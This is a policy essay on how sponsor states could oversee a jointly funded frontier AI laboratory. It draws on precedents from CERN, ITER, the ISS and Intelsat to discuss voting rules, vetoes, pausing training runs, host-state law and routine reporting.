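# Oversight of a Frontier AI System Jointly Funded by Many Governments

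## Joint AI projects and the precedents for them

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. To make one, a developer runs a training program on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model writes, reasons and codes well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Most frontier systems belong to private companies in the United States and China.

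Several governments could instead jointly fund one organisation to build and run such a system, as they have for particle accelerators, a fusion reactor and a space station. The governments that pay and have a say are its sponsor states. The host state is the sponsor where the main staff or data centres are located, and the council is where sponsors vote on the budget, the leadership and the main decisions. Oversight covers whatever the sponsors do to learn how the project uses their money and the AI system, and to change its course or stop it if they object to what they find.

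### Why states might share one

Most arguments for joint AI projects start with cost. *Frontier AI initiative*, a paper by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. CFG also puts the growth in development cost at 3.5 times a year. At that rate, a cost of $1 billion in 2027 would reach about $12 billion in 2029 (1 × 3.5 × 3.5). The actual rise will probably be smaller, since growth this fast rarely lasts and better training methods keep making a given level of ability cheaper. Even a much slower rise would be awkward for a treasury that has to fix its contribution five years ahead.

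A state that buys its AI abroad also depends on the seller. CFG names data theft, service restrictions and unfavourable terms of trade as the risks of relying on American or Chinese providers. Money protects a state least against service restrictions, because a foreign government can order a company to cut off a customer, and a customer with no model of its own then has nothing comparable to use.

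CFG's safety argument is that leading commercial labs are under pressure to "release or perish", whereas a public non-profit could spend longer making its models reliable. That may be right, but CFG also urges governments to act at once or "miss the boat", and sponsors who found a laboratory in order to catch up will also press it to release models.

Another reason for joint projects is the fear that one country will control a decisive technology alone. If frontier AI capability leads to military or economic dominance, a state without a frontier developer would rather own part of a joint system than depend on the only system's owner. Much of this fear remains within a joint project, because the host state controls the buildings, police and power supply, while the other sponsors rely on a treaty.

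### The European Future AI Initiative

The nearest real case is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission only days ago, on 2 December 2026. *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the Élysée, the French president's office, describes it as an open, non-profit research laboratory for work that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing power and engineering than universities can provide. The founders also hope to keep AI talent in Europe and help start new companies.

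The first phase is to provide more than 1 billion euros. Private founding partners have committed 800 million euros in seed funding over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, and the American chipmaker AMD. The participating countries plan to add access to public computers, amounting to 100 million GPU hours a year for five years. (A GPU is the type of chip on which developers train most AI models.) This is an in-kind contribution, meaning a share that a sponsor pays in equipment, computing time or staff instead of money. The pledge equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. That is substantial for research but small by frontier standards, since the company xAI was already training models on a cluster of about 100,000 such chips in 2024.

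EFAI is to take the legal form of a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), and the Commission has promised to fast-track the approvals. EU lawmakers created this form in 2022 so that groups of at least three member states could run digital projects together. The Commission must approve the statutes, after which the consortium has its own legal personality, an assembly of members and a director. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of operations.

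The known facts about the laboratory's governance are its non-profit status, its intended legal form and the existence of an advisory committee. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) names one committee member, Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS. These facts do not settle who appoints the director, whether the companies that put up the 800 million euros get votes, or who may inspect the laboratory's work. These questions matter more because companies will have supplied up to four-fifths of the money if the total stays near 1 billion euros, and one of them, AMD, sells the type of chip that such a laboratory needs. AMD's involvement also complicates the aim of relying less on American suppliers.

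It is also uncertain whether EFAI will build a frontier AI system in the sense used here. Telecompaper describes a laboratory for frontier models, while the launch announcement refers to open science and going "beyond large language models". France, Germany and the Commission had earlier planned a similar public-private non-profit, the European Frontier AI Initiative, for launch in the first quarter of 2026. CFG expected that initiative to do security-sensitive work and attract espionage, and asked for protection to match. It also wanted both technical and political people on the board and the lower committees, and fewer decisions by consensus. A laboratory can combine open science with tight security until it trains a model whose weights would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

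### Larger designs on paper

Researchers have proposed much larger joint projects, mostly aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis published the most radical design in 2023. Their Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would jointly fund it, share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on everyone else.

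CFG's own "CERN for AI" proposal, set out in 2024 and 2025, has the narrower purpose of developing trustworthy general-purpose AI. EU states would form its core, joined by partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. CFG estimated the cost at 30 to 35 billion euros over the first three years, about thirty times EFAI's initial funding. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative addressed its *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) to middle powers, states that have money and talent but no developer to rival the American and Chinese leaders. They could pool these resources to avoid dependence.

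Other designs give the United States or private companies a more central role. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, sketched a different "CERN for AI" in 2024, in which many countries and companies would pool resources for civilian AI. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI policy, suggested in 2025 that the United States and its allies form a public-private partnership to carry out frontier training runs. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the satellite consortium, which the United States would lead with allied countries as co-investors.

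For oversight, the most important difference among these designs is how they treat outside developers. MAGIC would forbid rivals, so its council could halt work for a year and lose only time. A council with competitors would fall behind with every pause. Its members would know this when they voted, so they may use the same formal powers far less. However, MAGIC's freedom to pause depends on a worldwide ban, and the proposal expressly leaves aside whether states would ever agree to one.

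### Four precedents

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954 with twelve member states and now has about two dozen, which pay roughly in proportion to national income. Physicists discovered the Higgs boson there in 2012 using its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider. CFG admires CERN's mix of more than 100 nationalities among its researchers and suggests that mixed teams make it easier to move resources to the best projects. The comparison with AI is weak, though. CERN's founders barred military work and required the laboratory to publish its results, which have no immediate buyers. The collider also took 14 years to go from approval in 1994 to its first circulating protons in 2008, and a frontier AI model would be out of date many times over in that period.

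ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. In 2006, China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed the agreement to build it. The EU bears about 45 per cent of the construction cost and the other six about 9 per cent each, mostly by supplying parts rather than money. The members first aimed to start the reactor in 2016, but the 2024 schedule puts the start of research operation in 2034. Rival governments have kept funding the project through years of political hostility. They can do so because fusion power is still decades from market and nobody can carry a reactor away. A jointly funded AI model would be easier to take, because its weights fit on a few hard drives.

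Fifteen states signed the current agreement on the International Space Station (ISS) in 1998: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European countries. The United States has paid by far the largest share of the cost, which is commonly estimated at more than 100 billion dollars. Each partner supplies and owns its own modules, and the partners settle many debts by barter, for instance by exchanging a laboratory module for a launch. The arrangement works because the station can be divided by country, at least legally, and because the Russian and American segments depend on each other to stay in orbit. A trained model can't be divided this way, because every sponsor's contribution goes into the same set of weights, and a sponsor that holds a full copy can run it without the others.

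Intelsat is the closest precedent to a joint AI project in commercial value. From 1964 its members jointly owned a satellite system that carried telephone calls and television across the oceans, starting with Early Bird in 1965. The American company Comsat initially held 61 per cent, Western European countries about 30 per cent, and Australia, Canada and Japan most of the rest. Members later invested in proportion to their use of the system and earned a return on their investment. Like Intelsat, a joint AI project would have paying customers, a dominant sponsor and a product of strategic importance to states. Intelsat differed in that its customers received signals but never the satellite itself, and a satellite in 1965 could not improve so fast that an agreement about it was out of date within a year. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, so a founders' promise to keep a valuable joint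 system in public hands may not last.

### Seven sponsors and one project

The problems of oversight are easier to follow in a hypothetical project where seven sponsor states together pay 10 billion euros over five years, or 2 billion a year, to build and run one frontier AI system. State A is the host. An outside review of the project's contracts would cost 4 million euros and prevent 40 million of expected waste. Each sponsor would share in the saving in proportion to its share of the budget.

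| Sponsor | Share of budget | Contribution over five years | Part of the 40 million saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (host) | 30% | €3.0 billion | €12.0 million |
| B | 20% | €2.0 billion | €8.0 million |
| C | 15% | €1.5 billion | €6.0 million |
| D | 12% | €1.2 billion | €4.8 million |
| E | 10% | €1.0 billion | €4.0 million |
| F | 8% | €0.8 billion | €3.2 million |
| G | 5% | €0.5 billion | €2.0 million |

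Economists call the underlying difficulty a principal-agent problem. A principal hires an agent to act on its behalf, but the agent knows more about the work and has aims of its own. One part of the problem is hidden action, as when the sponsors cannot see whether the staff ran a safety test thoroughly or in a hurry. Another is hidden information, as when the director knows that the next model will be late and the council does not. Bonuses, audits and threats of dismissal all reduce the problem but have drawbacks.

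The problem is worse with several principals. Together the seven sponsors would gain 36 million euros from the review. States A to D would each come out ahead even if they paid for all of it, but each would prefer that another state paid. E would break even, and F and G would lose by paying alone. If every state waits for another to pay, the review doesn't happen. If all seven send their own reviewers, they spend 28 million euros to learn the same thing, and the project's staff spend much of their time answering questionnaires. The standard remedy is to charge the review to the common budget. G would then pay 200,000 euros for a saving of 2 million.

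States that share a budget can still have different interests. Suppose that 28 million of the 40 million wasted would have gone to firms in state A, the host. Stopping the waste saves A's treasury 12 million but loses its firms 28 million in orders, so its delegate may cast doubt on the review. Safety distorts incentives differently, because a stolen or badly behaved model could harm G as much as A, although G pays a sixth as much. A sponsor's share of the budget is therefore a poor measure of its stake in knowing the truth.

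Hawkins, Lake, Nielson and colleagues, in *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), distinguish a collective principal from multiple principals. States acting as a collective principal first agree among themselves and then give the agent one instruction, while multiple principals each have a separate contract with the same agent. A joint AI project would probably have both arrangements, because the council would vote on the budget and a state that lends a data centre would want a separate agreement with its own conditions. This lets a director who dislikes an instruction from the council look for a sponsor who also dislikes it, though the voting rules determine how much that sponsor can block.

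### Police patrols and fire alarms

Principals can look for problems themselves or wait for someone to report them. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz gave these methods their usual names in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), an article on how the United States Congress supervises government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, through hearings, field visits and studies. In fire-alarm oversight, they set rules that let citizens and interest groups see what an agency is doing, complain and seek a remedy, and they step in when someone complains.

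McCubbins and Schwartz defended Congress against scholars who said it neglected oversight because it patrolled so little. They argued that it had sensibly chosen to rely on alarms, which are complaints from people outside Congress. Legislators who patrol spend much of their time looking where nothing is wrong, and they still miss whatever falls outside their sample. In an alarm system, complainants bear much of the burden and direct legislators to violations that someone cares about.

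The argument for relying on alarms applies poorly to a secretive laboratory. Alarms depend on outsiders noticing a problem. A farmer who loses a subsidy knows it, but nobody outside the example project would notice that its staff had skipped a test. The people able to raise an alarm would mostly be employees, who depend on the project for their careers and perhaps on the host state for their visas. When sponsors keep secrets from one another, even fewer people can notice a problem. Alarms also work best when harm is gradual, because the first complaint leaves time to prevent the rest, whereas a complaint made after the model's weights are stolen comes too late to prevent the theft.

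Patrols have the opposite weakness, because the project can prepare for a visit. In 1994, Arthur Lupia and McCubbins showed that principals learn from an alarm when the person who raises it shares their interests or faces a penalty for lying. An engineer who risks a job to report a fault only partly meets the second condition, because the risk discourages many true reports as well as frivolous ones. Oversight of a joint AI project should therefore rely more on patrols than McCubbins and Schwartz thought right for Congress, with alarms to catch what the patrols' samples miss.

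### A laboratory or an inspectorate?

Many people who worry about frontier AI think governments should set up an inspectorate with power over private developers and should not build frontier AI themselves. They see a government laboratory as a costly distraction. In *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, argued for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with authority to inspect the most capable projects, require audits and test compliance with safety standards. The IAEA's regular budget is a little over 400 million euros a year, about a fifth of what the example project would spend. A new laboratory would also add another competitor and another set of model weights that could be stolen.

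Owning a project can also bias a government's judgement of it. The United States Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split the agency after years of complaints that it put promotion ahead of regulation. Governments that had spent 10 billion euros on a model would face the same temptation to favour promotion if their own inspectors advised against using it.

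Defenders of a joint laboratory answer that inspectors can go only where a state lets them in. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty weeks later. Britain or Poland has no right to inspect a data centre in Texas, but sponsors of a joint project can write a right of access into its founding agreement before they pay. An inspectorate also does not help a country that fears losing its supply of AI. Some defenders also argue that only people who train frontier models can judge them, but this argument is weaker because an inspectorate can hire such people.

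Belfield's 2025 proposal combines joint development with inspection. Alongside the allied partnership, it includes an international agency to monitor national regulators and an agreement to deny advanced chips to states without certified regulation. Combining the two seems sounder than choosing between them. A state concerned only with the safety of other people's models should fund inspection, because a laboratory is an expensive and indirect way to influence those models. If a state also fears for its own supply of AI, it has a reason to build, but once it builds with six others it also needs inspectors who have the right to enter the shared laboratory and whose careers don't depend on it.

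## Setting votes, vetoes and the law that applies

The founding treaty should include the inspectors' right of entry and every other power the sponsors will need, because adding one later will be hard. An amendment to the CERN or ITER treaty takes effect only when every member has accepted it, so a state that benefits from a gap can block the amendment that would close it. The first negotiation is therefore most sponsors' best chance to limit the host, the largest funder and the director.

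### What the project may do

Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bans military work, requires publication, and limits the laboratory to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and closely related work. As amended in 1971, the article also lists accelerators by energy. Two-thirds of all member states must approve any programme outside that list, or any change to a programme that the council has already defined.

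An AI project could copy the list of machines by naming the largest training run it may carry out, measured in computing operations, and requiring a new vote for anything larger. William MacAskill's draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI" sets a similar limit on work outside the joint project. The draft appears in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from Forethought, the research group he belongs to. Member states would need the project's permission to train their own model with more than 10^27 operations. Any such limit goes out of date as better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computing, and the draft lets the project revise it.

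If the sponsors promise to use the system only for peaceful purposes, their treaty would have to define the forbidden uses or name the body that rules on doubtful ones. The ISS partners made the same promise in their 1998 agreement, attached to the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), but under Article 9 the partner that supplies a module decides whether a proposed use of it is peaceful. The seven sponsors would share a single model, so they couldn't each decide separately which uses are peaceful.

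### How the precedents vote

Each CERN member state can send up to two delegates and has one vote, regardless of how much it pays. Under Article V of the CERN Convention, ordinary decisions need a simple majority of the states voting, and the budget needs two-thirds. A state loses its vote if its unpaid contributions exceed what it owes for the current and previous years combined.

If all states have equal votes, those that contribute little can decide how to spend the money of those that contribute most. CERN therefore uses a double majority, in which a proposal needs the support of enough states and of states that pay enough of the contributions. An early draft resolution by CERN set the contribution threshold at two-thirds for the budget and the medium-term plan. A later one, CERN's *Draft Council Resolution on an Additional Double Majority Procedure*, added a 51 per cent threshold for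 most other financial business until the Large Hadron Collider was complete. The collider is now finished, but the 51 per cent threshold remains in the terms of reference for CERN's Finance Committee (CERN, 2022), on which every member state sits. To recommend a budget, the committee needs the support of two-thirds of the states voting. Those in favour must also pay 70 per cent of the contributions of the states present, with abstentions counting against, and 51 per cent of all contributions. Contract awards need only a simple majority of states, so the largest contributors can't veto a contract because it went to another country's firm.

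ITER gives more votes to the member that pays most, but not in proportion to its payment. Under Article 6 of the ITER agreement, which accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), the seven members must try for consensus and hold a weighted vote if they fail. Under the draft weights in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision concerning the conclusion, by the Commission* (2006), Euratom, the European atomic energy community through which the EU takes part, has three votes during construction and the other six members have one each. Euratom therefore has a third of the votes but pays about 45 per cent of the cost. A decision needs six of the nine votes, so the other members can outvote Euratom if they all agree, but Euratom can block a decision with one ally.

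For ITER's operating phase, the draft allocates 20 votes: six to Euratom, three each to Japan and the United States, and two each to China, India, South Korea and Russia. A decision needs 11 votes from at least four members. Euratom, Japan and the United States together have 12 votes but still need a fourth member. Any five of the other six members can outvote Euratom. The negotiators evidently wanted financial contributions to affect voting power without letting the richest three members control the project.

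The International Space Station partners don't weight votes. Article 7 of their agreement makes consensus the goal and gives the United States the lead role in management. Separate memoranda between NASA and each partner's agency set out what happens when consensus fails. Article 8.1.b of NASA and the European Space Agency's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998) provides for a coordination board with a NASA chair, who decides if the board can't agree "within the time required". The chair can't decide political questions, which go to consultation between the partners. A partner that objects to a technical decision may decline to carry it out on its own modules while the consultation lasts.

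This last right makes American leadership tolerable to the smaller partners, since each can refuse to operate its own piece of the station as told. A sponsor of a joint AI model has no such piece unless it lends the project a data centre. If it pays only in cash and accepts a chair with the power to decide, it gives up its main way of resisting decisions it opposes.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the 1964 Intelsat agreement tied each member's votes and investment to its expected use of the satellites. New members could take at most 17 per cent of the votes, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion, so the United States could never fall below 50.5 per cent. (MacAskill and Hadshar put its initial share at 60.1 per cent, but the 50.5 per cent floor fits the more usual figure of 61 better, since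 83 per cent of 61 is 50.6.) Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American vote plus 12.5 per cent from other members, so they required at least some European support.

Intelsat also had a rule for breaking deadlocks. On budgets, contracts, launches and satellites, the extra 12.5 per cent of the vote required fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5 per cent, so Europe could delay a launch but not block it permanently. The American advantage was temporary, and a new agreement capped the American vote at 40 per cent from 1973. The United States had expected to lose influence later and had accepted this in return for a quick start.

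Intelsat's members took most of their decisions unanimously, but the voting weights still mattered. A delegate who knows the vote is lost will usually settle for a small concession and join the majority, so the formal rule determines who has to ask for concessions.

### When consensus is too slow

CERN's council rules (2023) define consensus as general support with no vote and no stated objection from any member state. In practice this gives every state a veto, which supports CFG's call for fewer decisions by consensus. A project that trains a new model every few months can't wait each time for the slowest government to agree, and a state with a veto on everything can trade its consent on one matter for a favour on another.

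Consensus still suits some decisions. CERN requires it for admitting associate members, where a refusal does little harm and a quarrel could last for decades. It also suits a project that depends on what its sponsors supply, because a state that has lost a vote may deliver its chips late. The sponsors of an AI project could sensibly keep consensus, or something close to it, for steps they can't undo, such as publishing the weights or admitting a new sponsor, because delay leaves things as they were. Consensus works badly for decisions with a deadline, because a sponsor that prefers the result of not deciding can block agreement until the deadline passes.

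### MacAskill's 52 per cent

MacAskill's design follows early Intelsat closely. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and vote accordingly. Eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, which mainly means having stopped training their own frontier models. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would get no votes. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model and which principles should govern its behaviour, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

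The main argument for this is feasibility. The United States leads in AI and could go ahead alone, so MacAskill offers it control of daily business in return for limits on its power over the largest decisions. A single government with a majority can also act quickly. However, one aim in Forethought's note is that no single country should end up in control of superintelligence. A country that wins every ordinary vote also chooses most of the managers, suppliers and timetables that shape the large decisions before they reach the board.

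The two-thirds threshold is also weaker than it looks, because the United States could meet it alone. If companies buy the whole 23 per cent, or nobody has bought it yet, only 77 per cent of the equity carries votes. The American 52 per cent is then 67.5 per cent of the voting equity, just over two-thirds. MacAskill does not specify whether equity without votes counts towards the total. If it doesn't, the only real check on the United States is the consent of the other founders, which appears in his summary but not in the draft treaty at the end. A government negotiating from this text should ask for the consent requirement to be added to the treaty before it argues about percentages.

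### The example project votes

The table applies several rules to a proposal that state A opposes in the example project, where sponsors A to G pay 30, 20, 15, 12, 10, 8 and 5 per cent. The row on bands is based on the rules of Fusion for Energy (2009), the EU's agency for ITER. Out of a total of 70 votes, those rules give five to large countries such as Germany and two to smaller ones such as Greece. In the example project, A has three votes, B, C and D have two each, and E, F and G have one each.

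| Voting rule | Needed to pass | Who can overrule state A |
|---|---|---|
| By contribution, two-thirds | 66.7% | All six others together (70%) |
| By contribution, three-quarters | 75% | Nobody |
| Bands of 3, 2 and 1 votes, two-thirds | 8 of 12 votes | The six others, even without one of E, F or G |
| One vote each, two-thirds | 5 of 7 states | Any five of the others |
| One vote each, plus 51% of contributions | 5 states and 51% | Any five of the others that include B |
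| One vote each, plus 70% of contributions | 5 states and 70% | All six others together (70%) |

If votes are weighted by contribution and decisions need a two-thirds majority, the other six governments can overrule A only if they are unanimous. Together they hold 70 per cent of the votes, but without G they hold 65 per cent and lose. A therefore needs only one ally to block a decision, and G, which pays 5 per cent, is the cheapest to win over. It might ask for no more than a small research centre. If the threshold is 75 per cent, A can block decisions alone, although a minister reading the draft may see the change from two-thirds as a technicality.

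If each state has one vote, the smaller payers can commit the larger payers' money. Five states can bind the project, and C, D, E, F and G together pay exactly half of its costs. Adding CERN's 51 per cent test would leave them one point short, so they would have to win over A or B. The 70 per cent test that CERN uses for budgets would bring back A's near-veto. For decisions about money, a double majority with the lower threshold seems the fairest of these rules, because it protects the large payers from having others decide how their funds are spent and gives no state a veto.

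### A vote to stop a training run

All these rules favour the outcome that applies when no proposal passes. For a budget, this is usually last year's budget, but for a training run it depends on how the founders worded the question. Suppose a test halfway through a run gives an alarming result. B, C, D, E and F want to stop, while A and G want to go on. If stopping needs two-thirds of the votes by contribution, the five fall short with 65 per cent and the run continues. If continuing needs two-thirds, the same votes stop the run, because A and G have only 35 per cent.

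The sponsors should therefore vote on permission to continue. A treaty can set what engineers call hold points, stages that work may not pass until a named authority gives permission, before each large run and at fixed intervals within it. The two-thirds rule that protected the host would then protect states that have doubts about continuing. The drawback is that any group of states with more than a third of the votes, such as B and C together, could blackmail the others by withholding permission until it got something unrelated.

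A short stop with an expiry date reduces that danger. Two sponsors, for instance, might be able to halt a run for 14 days, after which it would resume unless a larger group voted to extend the stop. The voting threshold would rise with time, whereas Intelsat's fell. At 2 billion euros a year, a 14-day stop would cost the example project at most about 77 million euros, even if all its staff and chips stood idle. A false alarm would be expensive, but a state that raised several would soon lose the allies it needed for an extension. No voting rule can prevent the host from continuing a run in secret.

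MacAskill's list of major decisions covers deployment and the release of weights but not halting a training run. Under his rules the United States could therefore decide alone whether to halt one, apart from the emergency switches he would give every founder. This gap is surprising given how much he values the ability to pause. A model may be dangerous before deployment, since spies can steal it during training and its own developers can misuse it.

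The meeting rules matter as much as the voting threshold. At CERN, the council's president or at least five member states can call an extraordinary session. The normal notice is ten days, which the president may waive in extreme urgency. But any state can insist that delegates receive the papers for an urgent decision seven days ahead, so a single delegation can delay a vote for a week. Five states are about a fifth of CERN's members, but in a council of seven they would be enough for a two-thirds majority. ITER's council normally meets twice a year. An AI council needs a duty officer in every capital and a rule that lets one or two sponsors call a remote meeting within hours. It also needs a rule for what happens to the run if too few delegates respond.

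### The unanimity list

Article 6 of the ITER agreement lists the matters on which all seven members must agree. They include the director-general's appointment and replacement, the total budget, changes in how members share the cost, and new members. The last item, a waiver of legal immunity, is in the same sub-paragraph as "such other powers as may be necessary" for the organisation's work. Read literally, the sub-paragraph requires the council to be unanimous before it uses any power the drafters did not foresee.

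This is a modest risk for a fusion reactor, because its builders know most of the ways it can go wrong. The surprises in an AI project will be larger and more frequent. CERN's treaty has the opposite default, and a simple majority decides whatever the text doesn't cover. An AI treaty would do better to let a simple majority approve unforeseen measures that add caution, but set a high threshold for those that remove it. Delegates would sometimes disagree about which kind a measure was, so someone such as the council's chair would need the power to rule immediately.

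### The director and the expert boards

If dismissing a director requires a unanimous vote, the director can stay in office with the support of a single sponsor. ITER has this rule for its director-general, who serves a five-year term that the council may extend once. In the example project, state G, which provides 5 per cent of the budget, could keep a failing director in office even if every other sponsor voted for dismissal. CERN's council can dismiss its director-general by a vote of two-thirds of all member states. CERN's rule is better for an AI project because a director could hide so much from the council.

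The director's control over council meetings is easier to overlook. CERN's director-general is also the council's secretary, who sends out the notices and helps to prepare the agenda. This is convenient at a physics laboratory, but an AI project's council will sometimes meet because it suspects the director of hiding something. It should have its own secretariat and the right, which ITER's council has, to meet without the director. The director should be able to stop any work immediately without asking, but should need the council's permission to restart it.

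CFG's "CERN for AI" would leave control with the member states and add two boards of experts. This division of labour is reasonable because governments have to answer to taxpayers for the money and to everyone for the danger, but few of their delegates could find the flaw in a training plan. However, a council in a hurry can ignore its experts, most easily when they advise delay. If the director also suggests who should sit on the boards, the members may be people who are unlikely to object.

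CERN has a procedure that would give such boards some force. Under its council rules, a proposal that needs the Finance Committee's support and fails to get it returns to the management or the committee for more work, and the council may vote only after a second refusal. An AI project could apply the same rule to its safety board, so that the council could approve a training run or deployment over the experts' objections only after they had refused it twice. Any such vote should be recorded by name, whereas at CERN any two states can demand a secret ballot on most questions.

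This might not work as well as it has at CERN. The draft resolution on double majorities records that the council had never in practice contradicted its Finance Committee. But the committee consists of the member states' own representatives, so the council was mostly following advice from its own members. Outside experts who told seven governments to shelve a 10-billion-euro model would have less support on the council.

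### Whose safety law applies

The founders of an international organisation usually give it immunity, so national courts can't try it or enforce judgements against it. This is meant to stop the host state from using them to control the organisation. Immunity does not by itself release the organisation from the law, and a treaty can require it to obey a country's rules even though no court there could convict it.

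ITER, for example, must observe French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, occupational health, the environment and protection against malicious acts under Article 14 of the ITER Agreement. Under Article 12, its immunities do not reduce that duty. French law classes the reactor as a basic nuclear installation, a type of site with its own licensing system. The European Commission explained in 2006 that the director-general would be responsible for nuclear safety on terms set by the French authorities. ITER's staff may not take instructions from any government, except as Article 14 requires. In 2022 the French regulator withheld permission for part of the reactor's assembly.

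Council decisions on these subjects also need the agreement of the host party, which is Euratom, not France. A majority of members can't vote to relax compliance with French safety law.

CERN could not simply adopt one country's law, since its tunnels run under the border between Switzerland and France. Its convention leaves immunities to agreements with each member state, and requires the agreements with host countries to regulate their "special relations" with the laboratory. In 2010 CERN, France and Switzerland signed a joint agreement on radiation protection and safety. Under that agreement, CERN writes its own safety rules and the authorities of both countries review how it applies them. This avoids conflicting demands from two sets of inspectors. It also relies more on the laboratory's good faith than ITER's arrangement does, which is easier to accept for an accelerator than for a reactor.

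The French model is the stronger one for a dangerous project, but an AI project would have trouble copying it. France had a detailed nuclear licensing law and an experienced regulator before ITER arrived. Few countries have anything similar for frontier AI, and their existing laws may not apply to a public laboratory. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts models built solely for scientific research. A promise to obey the host's laws would do little to constrain the project if the host had no suitable law.

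The host can also change its law. Its parliament might relax a rule that was delaying a run, for example, if local firms held the project's contracts. Under the ISS memorandum, NASA sets the station's overall safety requirements, and ESA writes requirements for its own modules that must "meet or exceed" NASA's. An AI treaty could similarly set a minimum standard, with the host's law applying wherever it was stricter. The council could tighten the standard by an ordinary vote but loosen it only by a large majority. If the data centres were in several countries, the sponsors would also need joint inspectors, much as CERN has.

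Immunity can make it harder for outsiders to get compensation. Under Article 15, ITER compensates people for damage for which it is legally liable, without waiving its immunity, and its members are not liable for its acts. If a claim exceeds ITER's annual operating budget and its insurance, the council can raise more money only by unanimous vote. A reactor's neighbours live mainly in the host state, whose government can speak for them, but an AI model could injure people in a country that has no seat on the council. An AI project with immunity should therefore be required to have insurance or a compensation fund, and should accept arbitration of claims from anywhere.

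The European Future AI Initiative would not have the immunities of a treaty organisation like CERN, because its founders have chosen the EU consortium form, which is governed by EU law and the law of the country where the consortium has its seat. People with a claim against it would more easily find a court to hear them, but members other than the host country would have less protection against the host country's courts.

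### What an AI host agreement would have to add

The files containing the model's weights will be the most valuable thing on the site. Ordinary immunity for an organisation's property might cover them, but the sponsors should not leave that question for the host state's lawyers to settle in an emergency. The agreement should bar the host's courts, police and intelligence services from copying the weights or ordering staff to hand them over. Dividing control of the weights among several countries would make this promise easier to believe.

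Private contractors are a bigger gap in the treaty's protection. If the project rents computing from a company in state A, that company has no immunity, and A's government can order it to open its servers or switch them off. MacAskill proposes that one or more companies develop the model itself, which would put most of the work outside the treaty's protection. The host would have to promise not to use its powers over contractors to reach the project's system, and the contracts would have to require contractors to admit the sponsors' inspectors.

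Those inspectors also need visas. CERN's convention encourages members to exchange staff but does not affect their immigration laws. If the AI agreement had the same exception, the host could keep out an inspector it found inconvenient while still honoring its promise of access to the building. The agreement should require the host to admit, within a stated number of days, any inspector the council appoints, and should allow refusals only on grounds that the other sponsors can examine.

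ITER's host party has to supply the site and its services, and an AI host would similarly have to guarantee electricity and network connections. The agreement should forbid the host to use the supply as a bargaining tool but allow a named safety authority to shut it off, because cutting the power is one of the surest ways to stop a dangerous run.

The project needs a faster way to settle disputes than either laboratory has. If ITER's members can't settle a dispute by talking, one of them may ask for mediation, which must begin within 30 days and finish within another 60. Arbitration follows only if the parties agree to it. A training run could be over before the mediator reported. The agreement should therefore state what happens in the meantime. The safest rule is to keep the disputed run paused and bar anyone from moving the weights until the dispute ends or the council votes to continue.

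## Monitoring the project from day to day

A hold point works only if the council knows when work has reached it. Periodic audits and capability tests will give the sponsors a detailed picture a few times a year, but the project could start and finish a training run between two of them. The sponsors therefore also need to know, from day to day, which models the project is training and using, who can reach the weights, whether a system has done anything it shouldn't, and whether the staff are worried. Most of the ways they could get this information depend on the goodwill of the managers they oversee.

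### Scheduled reports

Regular written reports are the cheapest way to monitor the project. If the director must give the same figures every quarter, delegates can compare quarters and will notice if a figure that has worsened is left out. But the project writes the reports itself, and its staff may have been using a new model for ten weeks by the time a delegate reads one. A director who wants to keep the council ignorant can also change a definition between reports or send 400 pages the day before a meeting.

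*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out when technical teams would report in a project run by the United States government alone. They would report at regular intervals, whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) had grown by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. Under the companies' own safety frameworks, OpenAI re-tested its models at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew tenfold in a year, reporting at every doubling would produce three reports, while reporting at every sixfold increase would produce only one.

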